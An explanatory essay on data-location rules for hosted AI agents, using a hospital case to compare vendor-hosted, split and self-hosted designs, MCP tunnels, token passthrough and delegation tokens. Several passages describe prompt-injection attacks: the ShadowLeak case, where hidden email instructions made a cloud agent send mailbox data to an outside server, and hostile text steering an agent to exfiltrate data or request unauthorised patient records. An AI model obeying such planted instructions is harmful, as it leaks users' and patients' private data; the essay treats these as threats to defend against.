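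Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* reports that the thieves searched the data for further credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the campaign spread to Drift's connections with other services. Google then advised customers to treat any tokens for those connections as compromised.

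The thieves did not need to mislead the chat agent or break into a customer's network. A customer with perfect control of its own laptops could still have lost its Salesforce data, because the tokens worked without those laptops. Salesforce could have limited the damage by accepting Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's addresses. This location rule would have blocked a thief connecting from elsewhere, but not one working through Salesloft's systems.

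Central hosting did speed up the response. Salesloft revoked all active tokens, which would have taken far longer if hundreds of companies had each held their own. The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but TheNote reports that logs remained available to investigators. A hospital that uses a hosted agent should therefore keep logs at the services the agent connects to, since those logs do not depend on the agent's vendor.

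A customer that cannot monitor an agent's network traffic can miss data leaking out through it. In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that runs in OpenAI's cloud and that users could connect to Gmail. Radware showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send personal information from the mailbox to an outside server.

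The data left from OpenAI's cloud, so it never passed through the user's computer or an employer's firewall. An agent on a laptop might have followed the instructions in the same email, but the employer could have blocked or recorded the connection. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings, and users did not have to install anything. Radware demonstrated the flaw but did not report any theft, so there is no victim count to compare with Drift's.

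Neither attack involved a staff computer, so a hospital that chose full hosting mainly to protect its laptops would have gained no protection from either one. It would still have benefited from the vendors' ability to respond for all their customers at once.

### One tool call in a split design

In May 2026, Anthropic began letting customers run the sandbox themselves while it kept the harness and the session record. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents this as a way to keep an agent's code, files and network traffic under the customer's controls.

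The hospital runs a program called a worker, which connects outward to a queue on Anthropic's servers, so the hospital does not have to open its firewall to incoming connections. If no worker is connected, the session waits in the queue. The hospital can therefore stop the agent's work on its machines by shutting down the worker.

Suppose the hospital's analyst asks this kind of agent to summarise the patient table, and the worker passes queries to the hospital's tool server.

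| What happens | Where | What the vendor receives or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst sends a request, and the service queues the session | Laptop, then vendor's cloud | The request |
| The worker claims the session and downloads the agent's skills (reusable instructions and scripts) and stored memory | Hospital | The originals of both |
| The model asks for a query | Vendor's cloud | The query, including the names of the table and columns |
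| The worker has the tool server run the query | Hospital | Nothing yet |
| The worker posts the result | Hospital to vendor's cloud | Every row in the result |
| The harness records the result and sends it to the model | Vendor's cloud | The rows, until the hospital deletes the session |
| The model writes the summary, and the laptop displays it | Vendor's cloud, then laptop | The summary |

The database password and the rest of the table stay in the hospital, as long as no result includes them. If a program in the sandbox returned only totals, only the totals would go to Anthropic. But Goel gives the example of a tool that fails and puts API keys in its error log. In a split design, the worker could send that log to the vendor as an ordinary result.

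Anthropic's descriptions of the arrangement are easy to misread. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promises that sensitive files and data "stay within your enterprise perimeter". In an early version of the instructions, it recommended self-hosted sandboxes for data that cannot leave the customer's network, but said on the same page that tool inputs and outputs still go to its servers. The promise holds for a file that the agent never opens, or one that it processes without returning the contents, but not for the patient rows in the table above.

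A "self-hosted" sandbox can also be off the customer's premises, since customers can rent one from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. With Cloudflare's version, the harness runs at Anthropic and the agent's code runs at Cloudflare, in an account the customer controls. If the hospital chose this option, the analyst's laptop might be the only hospital machine involved.

Moving the sandbox can even remove a restriction. Anthropic's tools for searching the web and fetching pages run on Anthropic's servers. In a fully hosted environment with limited networking, the customer's list of permitted hosts also applies to these tools. In a self-hosted environment, Anthropic does not apply such a list to them, so the customer has to set permitted or blocked domains on the tools themselves. A hospital that relied on its own firewall would miss this traffic. A misled agent might then be able to send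 data to an outside website from Anthropic's cloud, much as Radware's test agent did from OpenAI's.

### Tunnels to private tool servers

A customer can also let Anthropic's harness reach tool servers inside the customer's network through an MCP tunnel, which is in a limited research preview, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The tunnel and the self-hosted sandbox are independent, so a fully hosted agent can use a tunnel. The agent's own code then runs in Anthropic's cloud, but its database queries run in the hospital.

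According to Anthropic's *Architecture and components*, a small program in the hospital's network opens a connection outward to Cloudflare and keeps it open. Anthropic then sends requests inward over that connection to a proxy in the hospital, which passes them to the tool server. To the hospital's firewall, all of this is outgoing traffic, so an administrator who checked for incoming connections from outside agents would find none, even if one were querying the database all day.

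The tool server could not recognise the agent by its source address either, because the connection comes from the hospital's own proxy. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends requiring OAuth on every tool server behind a tunnel, which lets the server decide what each user may read.

Encryption runs from Anthropic's servers to the hospital's proxy. Cloudflare carries the requests but cannot read them, although Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* notes that Cloudflare receives metadata about the connection. Anthropic can read the requests and results because its servers encrypt and decrypt the traffic. It takes responsibility for sending requests only to tunnels the customer owns, while the customer must protect the tunnel's keys and configure each tool server.

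### Similar designs from other vendors

Other companies' descriptions of related arrangements do not always identify which part of the agent moves. The Datatech Times' *Coder launches Agent Relay to run Cursor AI inside regulated enterprises* (2026) describes a relay from Coder that lets banks, defence agencies and governments run Cursor's cloud agents "on their own infrastructure". Cursor already sells a split product in which the customer runs the tools, so that phrase does not establish where the harness and model run or where the results go. A bank considering the relay should ask about all three.

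Warp, whose coding agents can also run on customers' machines, uses outgoing connections like Anthropic's and stores data about each run separately from the workspace, so a rule that covered only the workspace would miss that data. OpenAI has also added local execution to its kit for building agents, but according to VentureBeat, its design does not separate the harness from tool execution as Anthropic's does. A location rule would then usually have the same result whether it applied to the harness or to tool execution, but the text that the harness sends to an outside model would still leave the network.

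*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) is more explicit about what the platform's operator receives. It describes a system that lets an agent in one place act on a user's computer, browser or phone in another. The computer opens an encrypted connection to the Nexus cloud. When the agent issues a command, the cloud checks that the task has permission to use that computer for that action, then delivers it and returns the result. The paper acknowledges that the cloud receives these commands and results. Encryption protects them from eavesdroppers in transit, but not from the cloud's operator.

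Nexus also has a relay for reaching agents behind a private network's router, and the relay's operator may be able to read the traffic. Cloudflare can't read the traffic in Anthropic's tunnel. This gives the hospital useful protection against one intermediary, but in both designs the company that runs the platform still receives the patient rows.

The researchers tested whether a user could withdraw permission during a task. In all six tests, the agent completed a permitted read, the user's permission ended, and Nexus blocked the next write. This is good evidence that the control can stop a later action, though the sample is small. The control could not recover anything the earlier read had already sent to the cloud. The researchers also warn that their limits on file operations do not restrict shell commands, which keep all the privileges of the local account.

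### Hosting everything except the model

When Anthropic launched self-hosted sandboxes, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reported that customers could not run the whole agent on their own premises. Anthropic partly lifted that limit on 12 November, when its *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which customers can run the harness, sandboxes, credential store and session record.

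The model still runs elsewhere. The customer chooses whether to send requests to Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and can route them through its own gateway first. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, an analysis of the documentation, Vonk (2026) observes that every model call therefore leaves the perimeter mentioned in Anthropic's title. The calls include file contents, command output and web pages, which Vonk describes as "the agent's entire working memory, not just the question".

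This arrangement gives the hospital its own copy of the session record and control over how long to keep it. The hospital's agreement with the model's provider determines what the provider keeps. Because the customer stores the session, Anthropic makes an exception for the self-hosted service in its rules on zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep customers' requests. It lists no such exception for HIPAA, so an American hospital could not assume that self-hosting alone makes the service suitable for patient data.

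### Testing the hospital's rule

The hospital's rule allowed only agents running inside its network to read the patient table. "Running" could refer to the harness or to tool execution. The privacy officer might instead read the rule as requiring the results to stay inside the network. The table in this section applies each reading to five arrangements, assuming that the agent needs individual patient rows.

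| Arrangement | If the harness must be inside | If tool execution must be inside | If the results must stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hosting, with an uploaded copy of the table | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Full hosting, with a tunnel to the hospital's tool server | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Self-hosted sandbox on a hospital machine | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Self-hosted service with an outside model | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
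| Every part, including the model, on hospital machines | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The readings agree only when all the parts are in the same place. In the other three arrangements, an administrator could either allow or refuse the agent and still be following the rule. The self-hosted service is particularly awkward because the hospital might buy it to satisfy the rule, install everything the vendor offers, and then learn from its privacy officer that the agent still breaks the rule.

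Applying the rule to the results best fits its purpose of protecting patients' data, but it leaves out other things the hospital probably wants. If the tool server returned only totals, the patient rows would stay inside, and the rule would allow a vendor to hold the database password. The Drift theft is a good reason to care about who holds that password too.

A rule based on where the tools execute would be easier to enforce because the hospital controls the tool server, but it would allow an agent that sends every patient row to a vendor. A rule based on where the harness runs would exclude that agent but still allow a hospital-run harness that sends the same rows to an outside model.

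The phrase "our network" is ambiguous too. When a sandbox runs in the hospital's Cloudflare account, the hospital sets the network rules but Cloudflare operates the hardware.

### A condition for each part

The hospital can avoid these disputes by writing a separate condition for each of the agent's six parts and requiring the agent to meet all of them. The following version applies to individual patient rows. It defines a hospital machine as one that the hospital owns and administers, which excludes the Cloudflare account. The two right-hand columns assume that the hospital has contracts allowing the outside companies to process patient data.

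| Part | Condition | Vendor's harness with tools in the hospital | Self-hosted service with an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | On a device the hospital manages | Met | Met |
| Harness | On a hospital machine, or at a vendor with a contract for patient data | Met | Met |
| Model inference | On a hospital machine, or at a provider with a contract for patient data | Met | Met |
| Tool execution | On a hospital machine, through the approved tool server, with the vendor's own web tools switched off | Met | Met |
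| Credential store | On a hospital machine, outside the sandbox | Met | Met |
| Session record | In a database on a hospital machine | Not met | Met |
| Decision | Every condition must hold | Refuse | Allow |

Two administrators who know the same facts now reach the same decision even if they disagree about where "the agent" is, because the rule does not depend on that. If a part can run in several places, for instance because the harness can switch to a second model provider, each place has to meet the condition.

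The analyst can also learn from the refusal what could be changed. The hospital could move the session record by adopting the self-hosted service, or it could set looser conditions for totals and have the tool server return only those. If it trusted its vendor to delete sessions promptly, it might instead relax the condition on the record. Because the conditions are separate, the hospital can see these options, but it still has to judge which is right.

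The assumption about contracts would currently fail for Anthropic's hosted service, because Anthropic's HIPAA exclusion also covers self-hosted sandboxes. An American hospital would therefore have to refuse the vendor-hosted agent because of its harness, before considering where the session record was.

### What the rewritten rule costs

Someone has to find out where every part of each agent runs and keep that information up to date. A product's name is not enough, because what it covers can change. Anthropic described Managed Agents as a hosted service in April 2026, but by November the name covered three arrangements, each of which could get a different decision. Staff would also have to review an agent when a vendor added a web tool or the hospital changed its model provider.

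If the hospital had to run the whole service to meet the condition on the session record, it would take on a lot of work and lose some features. *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists customers' responsibilities, including securing the servers and sandboxes, installing updates and watching for unusual use. The self-hosted version lacks scheduled tasks and ready-made skills for Word, PDF and Excel files, and customers cannot transfer existing agents or sessions to it. The hospital would also need separate installations for groups of users it trusted to different degrees.

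The agent's shell in this version has all the rights of the worker that runs it, so the hospital also has to provide the isolation. Vonk points out that the server never deletes a session for being old. Unless the hospital schedules deletions, patient rows will accumulate in its own database instead of the vendor's.

A hospital may also need staff who can respond to safety problems overnight. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, cites a report in The New Stack that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. With full hosting, the vendor would do most of this work, and a small hospital could reasonably conclude that the vendor would do it better.

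### What still rests on the vendor's word

The hospital can check several conditions itself. It can inspect its devices, see which machine runs the query, confirm that the database password is in its own store, and look for the session record in its database. It can also test whether its firewall blocks the worker from reaching unlisted addresses.

The hospital cannot check the conditions on a vendor's harness or model in the same way. If the vendor runs the harness, the hospital depends on the vendor to apply the settings for web tools, keep unauthorised staff away from the record and remove every copy of a deleted session. A contract gives the hospital a remedy if the vendor breaks these promises, but the hospital has to find out about the breach some other way. Attestation could provide evidence about some of the software, if the vendor offered it.

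If the hospital runs the harness itself, it has to rely on fewer promises. According to Cornelißen's account of the documentation, Anthropic has no remote access to the self-hosted server or its logs. The hospital can support that promise with a firewall that lets the server connect only to its chosen model provider. It still has to trust the provider about how long the text is kept and in which country it is processed. Customers can choose a processing location in the settings of the Claude API, Anthropic's own interface to its models, while those using another provider have to choose a suitable cloud region. In either case, the hospital knows which option it selected but cannot observe the machine that processes the text.

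If the hospital uses the Claude API, each call carries identifiers for the session, agent and environment, which the customer cannot turn off. Vonk reports that, according to the documentation, these contain no names or content, though they encode when the customer's server created them. By default, another Claude model can also answer requests that a safety filter declines, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5.1. The change of model appears only in the session record. The customer can disable this fallback, and a hospital whose contract or approval covers only one model should do so before the agent reads any patient data.

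## What happens to location when tool servers call other services

A tool server often has to call a second service to finish a job, and the request may not show that an agent was involved. The hospital can decide which harnesses may use its own tool server. But when that server calls another service for data, the request comes from a hospital machine, wherever the agent is running.

When a tool server calls other services, it extends a delegation chain in which a user's authority passes to an agent, then to the tool server, then to those services. Engineers have developed several ways to carry a user's identity and permissions along such a chain, but hardly any of them carry location.

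### One request through three hops

Suppose the hospital's analyst asks for a summary that also needs blood test results from an outside laboratory's online service. The harness runs in a vendor's cloud, and the tool server runs in the hospital. The table shows the path the request takes if the tool server and the laboratory's service both use OAuth and follow MCP's rules.

| Hop | Caller | Token | Audience | What the receiver can tell about where the request began |
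|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop to harness | The analyst's browser | The analyst's login to the vendor's service | The vendor's service | The analyst's account and the laptop's network address |
| Harness to tool server | The MCP client in the vendor's cloud | An access token that the analyst approved at the hospital's authorization server | The hospital's tool server | The user and client behind the token, and an address in the vendor's cloud |
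| Tool server to laboratory | The tool server | The tool server's own token from the laboratory's authorization server | The laboratory's results service | Only that the hospital's tool server called |

The request no longer carries the laptop's address at the second hop, or the vendor's at the third. The laboratory would receive the same request if the harness ran on the analyst's laptop, or if no agent were involved and a nurse had filled in a form. If the laboratory accepts only hospital addresses, it will accept the request in all three cases. The results then go back through the tool server to the vendor's cloud.

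MCP's rules are designed to produce this outcome. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that fetches a document from a company's file store. The assistant's token works only at the file store, so to get anything from a storage service behind it, the file store must act as a client and obtain its own credential. The user consents only once, when the authorization server grants access, although the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards.

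The tool server could ask the analyst to approve its access to the laboratory too. The laboratory's token would then identify the analyst, but it would still list the tool server as the client. Salesforce was in much the same position during the Drift theft, when it received valid tokens for a connection its customers had approved.

### The confused deputy

A service that checks only its immediate caller can be tricked through that caller. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

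Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The licence was a kind of location rule because it gave a program authority based on where the program was stored. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous only when staff added the licence.

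The compiler needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

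The hospital's tool server can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose its token for the laboratory covers every patient, but the analyst may see only one ward. If the harness asks for a patient on another ward, the laboratory checks only the tool server's permission, so it returns the results. Nobody has stolen anything, and the request comes from the right machine. Goel's company-wide agent has the same flaw, since it could fetch documents that the employee asking for them could not open.

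An agent makes the problem worse because hostile text can influence which patient it asks for. The tool server can prevent this by checking the analyst's permissions before using its own broader ones. The laboratory could check instead, but it would need to know who the analyst is and which ward they work on.

### Mixing up customers

A remote tool server used by many organisations also has to keep their data separate. In June 2025 the project management software company Asana reportedly took its MCP server offline after finding a flaw that could have exposed one customer's data to users at other organisations. A rule about where customers' agents ran would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the shared server.

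Model Context Protocol warns of one way such a mix-up can happen. Since MCP no longer has sessions, a server that needs to keep data between requests gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, and the client sends it back with each later request. If the server treats possession of the handle as proof of identity, anyone who obtains or guesses a handle can reach another user's data. The server should store the data under both the handle and the user's identity, which it takes from the verified token.

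### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

The hospital's tool server could try to avoid the confused deputy problem by forwarding the harness's token to the laboratory. The laboratory might then learn who the analyst was and apply their permissions. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

One reason is that a forwarded token has to work at more than one service, so it loses the protection of being limited to a single audience. A client could also send the token directly to the laboratory and bypass the tool server's controls, such as limits on how many records the client may request.

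Passthrough also makes the logs misleading. Model Context Protocol notes that the second service may record an identity other than that of the server that forwarded the request. The tool server may also be unable to tell its clients apart if it can't read a token that another service issued. If the hospital investigated, it might find the analyst's name in the laboratory's log but no reliable record of which machine sent the request.

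The protocol's security guidance also describes a confused deputy problem involving consent. Some tool servers use one client ID at an outside service for all the MCP clients that call them. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip the consent screen next time, even though a different client is requesting access. The tool server therefore has to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and show the user the name of any new client before continuing.

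The passthrough ban prevents a server from misusing a token that it was only meant to check, and Dissanayaka calls it a structural defence against confused deputies. But the ban doesn't prevent a server from misusing its own authority, as Tymshare's compiler did without forwarding a credential. A tool server with a broad token for the laboratory can do the same while following the ban, and the laboratory has less information for detecting the misuse.

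### Speaking for a user and quoting one

The laboratory would need to know what it could safely conclude from a request that supposedly came from the analyst through two other programs. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation developed a theory of this in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). The theory treats people, machines, programs and network connections as principals, which can make statements such as "read this file". Only a connection or other channel can make a statement to a computer directly, so the computer has to infer everything else from what arrives on the channel.

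Their central relation is "speaks for", written ⇒. If A speaks for B, anyone who hears a statement from A may treat it as B's:

if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

An encryption key can speak for its owner, for example, and a terminal can speak for the person logged in at it. Quoting, written with a vertical bar, is much weaker:

(A | B) says s means A says (B says s)

When A quotes B, the quotation shows only that A has attributed the statement to B. Lampson and colleagues observe that "A could be mistaken or lying." If the hospital's tool server writes the analyst's name in a request, it is quoting the analyst. The laboratory can act on the quotation if it trusts the tool server to quote accurately, but it has no evidence from the analyst.

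The analyst could provide that evidence through a handoff, a statement that lets another principal speak for them. If the analyst signs a statement that the harness speaks for them, and the harness signs one that the tool server does too, the laboratory can check both signatures and conclude that the analyst's authority covers the request. That conclusion holds only until one of the statements expires.

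A full handoff would let the harness make any request on the analyst's behalf. Lampson and colleagues mention restricted versions, in which one principal speaks for another only for read requests or only for a particular file. The scope of a modern access token sets similar limits.

The theory can also represent location, up to a point. A long path may pass through machines that deserve different levels of trust, so the paper suggests identifying a requester as "Abadi working through a remote machine" instead of "Abadi". The hospital could then give the analyst more access through a hospital workstation than through a vendor's server. It could also require the analyst and an approved machine to make the request jointly.

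But the theory identifies a machine by a name or a key, and somebody still has to establish where that machine is. The paper lists network addresses among the possible channels but describes them as not very secure. It favors digital signatures, which remain convincing even if the signed message comes from an untrusted place. This is very useful for delegation, because a permission can pass through untrusted machines and remain valid. However, the receiver can't tell from a valid signature where the message has been.

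### Carrying the user's identity forward

RFC 8693, an OAuth standard, defines token exchange, a legitimate alternative to forwarding a token. A service gives an authorization server the token it received and gets back a different one for the next service it will call. The new token can name the analyst as its subject and the tool server as the actor, the party using the analyst's authority. The actor field can contain another actor field for the harness, so a single token can record the whole chain.

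The laboratory would then know that the analyst's request had passed through the harness and the tool server. However, RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only. A service should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, so under the standard the laboratory would not refuse a request because of the harness. The standard also does not define a field for where an actor runs.

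MCP's enterprise-managed authorization uses token exchange to put an organisation's identity provider, the system that handles its employees' logins, in charge of access to tool servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that companies had found repeated authorization prompts a major nuisance. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the process:

1. The analyst logs in to the agent's client through the hospital's identity provider, which gives the client a signed statement of who the analyst is.
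2. The client sends this statement back and asks for a grant to use a particular tool server. The identity provider checks the hospital's policy, including the analyst's groups and role and any conditional access rules.
3. If the policy allows it, the client takes the grant to the tool server's authorization server, which issues an access token.

The tool server's operator still makes the final decision on access. Atlassian, whose MCP server supports the process in a private beta, validates the grant and then issues its own limited tokens.

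The hospital could apply a location rule at the second step. The client contacts the identity provider directly, so the provider could refuse a request from an unapproved network. But the grant would not record that check. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind the process, lists fields for the user, the client, the audience, the expiry time and optionally how the user logged in, but none for the location of the user or the client. The draft permits additional fields, so a hospital could add one for location, though other organisations might not understand it.

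The draft slightly favours hosted agents over local ones. It recommends the process only for confidential clients, which can keep a credential secret, as a program on a vendor's server usually can. Dissanayaka's desktop assistant cannot do this, so it is a public client and should send the user through the ordinary consent screen. A hospital that preferred local agents might therefore have to accept more prompts.

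The process also doesn't extend to the laboratory. Parecki and colleagues forbid anyone to reuse a grant at a different authorization server further down the chain. The tool server could ask the hospital's identity provider for a new grant, but only if the laboratory accepted logins from that provider. The tool server would also need its own proof that the analyst had logged in, and the access token from the harness would not count as proof. The new grant could have an actor field, but the draft doesn't define how to fill it in or check it.

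Revoking access at the identity provider stops new grants, but the tool server's authorization server has issued its own access tokens, which may keep working until they expire. An example token in the draft lasts one day. According to MCP's documentation, however, revocation takes effect immediately across all clients.

Another IETF draft, AIMS, proposes combining OAuth with workload identity, the kind of machine-issued identity that SPIFFE provides. This comes closer to location because workload identity can establish which running program is making a request, on which host and under which cloud account, as *AI Identity* explains. But it describes the program on the other end of the connection, so the laboratory would learn about the tool server's host and not the harness's. When *AI Identity* reviewed the draft, its security sections were still marked as work to do.

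### Tokens whose holders can only narrow them

Token exchange requires an authorization server at every step. Some newer designs let whoever holds a token restrict it further without contacting a server. An agent with a token for reading two tables can then give a helper a version of the token that covers only one.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a chain of hashes. Each new restriction changes the token's signature:

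new signature = HMAC(old signature, new restriction)

HMAC mixes a secret with a message, and nobody can reverse the result. The holder passes on only the new signature, so the recipient can add restrictions but can't recover the old signature and remove one. To check the result, a service has to repeat the calculation from the original secret, so every service that can check a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this with public-key signatures, which a service can verify without being able to create.

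Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds an identity protocol for agents on top of Biscuit. The token is a series of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates work adds a block with its own signature, naming the recipient, the narrower permissions and the purpose. Writing *Pₙ* for the permissions in block *n*, the verifier requires

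*Pₙ* ⊆ *Pₙ₋₁* ⊆ … ⊆ *P₀*

In Prakash's example, a company's main agent may use any tool and spend up to $5. It lets a research agent search and browse with a limit of $0.50, and the research agent lets a short-lived helper search with a limit of $0.10. The helper can add a final block that records its result and the $0.03 it spent. Cloudflare's capability ceiling also limits what a task can do, but AIP puts the limits inside the token.

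The protocol appears to add little data or delay. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five delegations stays under 2.5 kilobytes, within the 8-kilobyte limit that Prakash gives for web request headers. Prakash ran a test ten times on one computer, with one agent delegating to another and both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. A real chain across several companies would add network delays, though the verifier can check the signatures locally and often won't need to contact an authorization server.

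The security results are weaker evidence than they sound. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. Repeating the same attack against a program with fixed rules mostly confirms that the rules work. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. Of the tested designs, only AIP has rules against the other two, which were delegating too many times and leaving out a delegation's purpose. The purpose rule is also easy to satisfy, since any non-empty field passes.

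Prakash acknowledges that the tokens do not stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has, or a careless service from skipping the checks. A thief can also use a stolen token until it expires, unless something else prevents it. The spending limit applies to each token separately, so an agent that issues two tokens for 50 cents each may have authorised a dollar of spending. AIP leaves tracking the total to other software.

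Prakash also motivates the protocol with a claim, which the paper attributes to a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, that none of about 2,000 MCP servers had authentication. That figure is a poor guide to MCP servers now, since fewer than half of those in the larger 2026 study of live remote servers offered tools without authentication. The argument for AIP does not depend on the Knostic figure, because authentication would not provide a record of delegation.

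The remedies differ a good deal in how much of the chain they record.

| Remedy | Identity it carries | Permissions it carries | Location it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience-bound token | Usually the user and the immediate client | Scope at one service | None |
| Token exchange with nested actors | The user and, optionally, every actor | Scope that the authorization server sets at each exchange | No standard field |
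| Enterprise-managed authorization | The user and the client | Scope, subject to the tool server's own policy | None, though the identity provider can check before it issues a grant |
| Workload identity, as in AIMS | The running program | None without OAuth | The immediate caller's host and cloud account |
| AIP | Whoever started the task and every agent that delegated | A narrower set at each delegation | None, though a policy can require an agent to belong to a named domain |

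AIP's domain check is the closest it has to a location rule. For example, a policy can require every delegating agent to belong to a domain called "internal". Membership in that domain describes who administers the agent rather than where it runs, and someone has to supply the list of members. A hospital could reasonably list an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud under the hospital's own account.

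### Adding a location condition

The hospital and the laboratory could use a token like AIP's for the analyst's request. The hospital's login system would sign the first block, the harness the second and the tool server the third.

| Hop | Who narrows the permission | What the token allows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to harness | The hospital's login system, for the analyst | Read the patient table and laboratory results for 40 patients, for 30 minutes |
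| Harness to tool server | The harness | Read laboratory results for those 40 patients, for 10 minutes |
| Tool server to laboratory | The tool server | Read haemoglobin results for those 40 patients, for 2 minutes |

The laboratory can verify that the request began with the hospital's grant and that nobody widened that grant along the way. If hostile text makes the harness ask for a forty-first patient, the laboratory refuses. This also deals with the confused deputy problem, provided the laboratory bases its decision on the token and ignores any broader permission the tool server has.

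Suppose the laboratory's contract adds that its results may go only to machines in the hospital's country. The harness could write "located in this country" in its block, and the signature would prove that the harness wrote it. In the terms of the 1992 theory, the laboratory would have only the harness's own statement about its location. The laboratory would need a statement from someone in a position to know where the harness runs, tied to the key that signed the block.

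| Part that receives results | Does it sign a block? | What the laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Yes | The hospital's signed statement of where the machine is, and attestation that links the tool server's key to that machine |
| Harness | Yes | The same from whoever runs the vendor's data centre |
| Model inference | No | A statement from the model's provider about where it processes the text |
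| Session record | No | A statement from the vendor about where it stores the record and any copies |
| User interface | No | Evidence of where the laptop is, which a device certificate does not provide |

Three of the five parts never appear in the token. The model needs no permission from the laboratory, because the harness includes the results in the text it sends to the model. Authority passes from the analyst towards the laboratory, and the data that comes back can reach machines that had no part in the request. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to a hosted service. The laboratory's condition is about sending the data, but the chain of blocks records only permission to read it.

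Ordinary attestation can't show which country a machine is in, so statements about the machines' locations would have to come from their owners or from a register of chips and their locations. The statements would also have to be recent, because a vendor may run many copies of a harness and move work between them, and the copy that signed the block may not be the one that receives the results. If the statement about the harness's machine were valid for one minute, the laboratory could rely on the whole chain for only that minute, even though the permissions lasted for two.

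The laboratory would also learn a lot about other companies' systems, including which cloud the vendor uses and which company supplies the model. Parecki and colleagues warn against disclosing unnecessary details about actors to other organisations, and a vendor might well refuse to provide those details.

A simpler arrangement would make the hospital responsible for everything on its side. The laboratory would require in its contract that the hospital keep the results in the country, and would check only that the request came from the hospital's tool server. The tool server would then require evidence about the harness, the model and the session record before it returned any results. The laboratory would rely on the hospital's word, as it does when a doctor telephones for a result. But the hospital, unlike the laboratory, has a contract with the vendor and can refuse to connect an agent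 whose parts it can't account for.
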